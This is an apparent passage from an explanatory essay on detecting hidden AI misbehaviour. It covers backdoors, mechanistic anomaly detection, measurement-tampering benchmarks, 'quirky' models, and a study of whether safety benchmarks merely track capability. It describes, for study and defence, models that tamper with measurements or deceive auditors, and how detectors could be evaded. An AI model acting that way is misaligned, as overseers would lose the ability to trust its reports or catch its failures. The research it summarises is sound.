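ARC acknowledged that it had no adequate definition of an "explanation", and it thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for large models would prove impossible. It proposed backdoors as a test case. A backdoor is a hidden behavior trained into a model and set off by a particular trigger. In the hard version, the defender must commit to a detection method before the attacker chooses how to insert the backdoor, so the test covers attackers who adapt to the defense.

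Mechanistic anomaly detection would not solve the tank problem in its original form. If a network has learned only the weather rule, it labels a Soviet tank under cloudy skies "US" for its usual reason, so there is no anomaly to flag. The method could help if the network normally identifies the type of tank but uses the weather when branches hide the turret. It may also raise false alarms. If the vault's owner installs a new kind of lock, the diamond stays in place for a reason that never occurred in training. It is unclear how to define "unusual" so that it includes the fake diamond and excludes the lock.

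### Tests of mechanistic anomaly detection

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) includes four datasets, one of which is based on the diamond example. Each input in that dataset is a short computer program in which a "robber" and a "protector" act on a list that starts with a diamond in it. Three measurements check whether the list still seems to contain a diamond, based on shine, hardness and printed description. In a "real positive", all three measurements are positive and the diamond is there. In a "fake positive", all three are positive but the diamond is gone, for example because the list now holds an equally hard rock and the program has overwritten the other two checks.

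The detector learns from a trusted set of simple programs, whose measurements are always right, and an untrusted set, whose measurements may be wrong. It never sees the correct answers for the untrusted set. Its score is its AUROC for telling real positives from fake ones.

One of the more successful techniques uses failed tampering as a clue. If two measurements report a diamond and the third doesn't, something has probably interfered with them, so Roger and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognize the internal activity that goes with inconsistent measurements. On stories about an AI that has to earn a certain profit and sometimes deceives its auditors instead, this technique worked best but was far from perfect. Some simple methods did worse than guessing on these stories, which means that a feature they learned from the trusted stories indicated the wrong answer in the untrusted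 ones. On a fourth dataset, where the task is to judge whether a program that passes its tests is correct, no new technique clearly improved on the simple methods. The paper is inconsistent about the diamond programs. According to its text, no technique came close to a detector trained on the correct answers, but according to its summary table, four did.

These datasets imitate a system that searches for good measurements, but no such system produced them. Roger and colleagues designed the kinds of tampering themselves, so the benchmark can't show what would happen if an optimizer kept trying until the detector accepted one of its attempts.

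EleutherAI, a research group, tested the idea on "quirky" language models, trained to answer accurately when a prompt began with "Alice" and to use an unreliable rule of thumb when it began with "Bob". After seeing only "Alice" prompts, a detector had to distinguish between the two ways of answering. According to the group's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, methods that traced how the model reached its answer did not consistently beat methods that used only its internal activations. The group also found it fairly easy to detect adversarial examples in image classifiers, but it didn't test whether an attacker could evade its detectors, so this was the easiest of Carlini and Wagner's three tests.

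Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, first corrected a flaw in the earlier tests. Every normal prompt had contained the name Alice, so a detector could succeed just by detecting that the name was missing. They replaced the two names, one for normal prompts and one for anomalous prompts, with 16 names of each kind, and tested the detectors on names and questions that were not in the detectors' training data. Detection became harder on almost every task, often much harder, because the detectors had been relying on the original names as a shortcut.

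They then tested many detectors on versions of two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Detectors that had seen only trusted examples reached an average AUROC of at most 0.85 for Mistral and 0.76 for Llama. The best detectors separated the two kinds of addition prompt perfectly. When the task was sentiment classification, the average detector did no better than guessing, even though Llama had learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name. Detectors that could also study the unlabeled test prompts did modestly better, but a system can't wait for a batch of prompts if the first failure would be a catastrophe.

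Using several detectors at once would not have helped much. Scores from different methods that used the model's activations had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, so these methods mostly failed on the same tasks. Methods that estimated how each part of the network affected the answer were more independent, with a correlation of about 0.6, but simply combining the two kinds did not improve the results.

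Johnston and colleagues conclude that the methods may be useful where little is at stake, but that high-stakes use probably needs better detection and evaluation. Even this may be optimistic about adversarial shift, because nothing in the experiments was trying to evade the detectors. Detection also worked worse on Llama, the more capable model, which is a little worrying, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

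### Whether benchmark gains count as safety progress

Dan Hendrycks and co-authors included anomaly detection in a 2021 list of open problems in AI safety. On that view, a better score on a benchmark like OpenOOD is progress in safety. But scores may rise only because models are getting better at everything. "Safetywashing", which Hendrycks co-wrote, measures how far this is true of other safety benchmarks.

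Ren and colleagues gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score by combining its results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, weighting the tests to capture as much of the difference between the models as possible. For image classifiers, they used ordinary ImageNet accuracy as the capability score. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability score. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical. Two ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%, so a safety benchmark at that level measures little that is distinct from capability.

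| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Accuracy on real photographs that classifiers find difficult | 97.9% |
| PGD on ImageNet | Resistance to alterations computed against the classifier | −41.8% |
| ANLI | Accuracy on sentences selected to fool older language models | 81.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resistance to prompts written to get around a chatbot's rules | −31.4% |
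| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Brier score, language | Accuracy and calibration combined | 95.5% |
| RMS calibration error, language | Calibration alone | 20.1% |

ImageNet-A and ANLI are fixed sets of examples selected to fool older models, and a newer model's score on them depends mostly on how capable it is. PGD computes a new alteration for each picture and each classifier, and more accurate classifiers did not resist it better. This supports the distinction between benign and adversarial shift, because improvements in general ability helped on fixed sets of hard inputs but not on inputs that an attacker selects for the model being tested.

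The choice of calibration measure can create apparent progress. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as accuracy rises. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence, and another is right 95% of the time and always reports 95%. Both are perfectly calibrated, so their Brier scores equal the second term. For a yes-or-no question, that is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first model and 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05 for the second. The second model gets a better score even though it is no better calibrated. The net score in AA-Omniscience has a similar weakness, since training a model on more facts can raise its score without making it any more likely to abstain when it lacks an answer.

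Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined mostly track capability, and that safety researchers should work on problems that will remain as models grow. This is sensible advice about where to spend effort, but it doesn't settle whether a problem has been solved. If larger models had stopped making confident mistakes about unfamiliar inputs, MIRI's problem would be smaller, whether the improvement came from safety research or from scale. A high correlation also doesn't show how far the best model is from making no serious mistakes. The rankings come from models released by mid-2024, so the correlations may be different now, and Ren and colleagues recommend measuring them again as training methods change.

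Their criticism of theory is less convincing. They argue that the intuitive reasoning of alignment theorists is a poor guide to research, and their examples of "dubious" arguments include the passage on unconstrained variables that MIRI used to explain the tiny screwdriver. But none of their benchmarks tests whether a system notices an ambiguity or keeps to a narrow concept while optimizing. The experiments with learned rewards test something close to this, and in those the optimizer pushed answers to extremes. In their discussion of adversarial robustness, they also call dubious the argument that learned scores must withstand an agent that optimizes against them, but the study's own results for PGD suggest that this problem persists as models become more accurate.

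The study doesn't cover anomaly detection, which it says lacked well-established benchmarks. It notes that researchers in out-of-distribution detection often compare detectors on the same underlying network, so that a better network isn't mistaken for a better detector. But it warns that such conventions tend to erode once a benchmark becomes popular.
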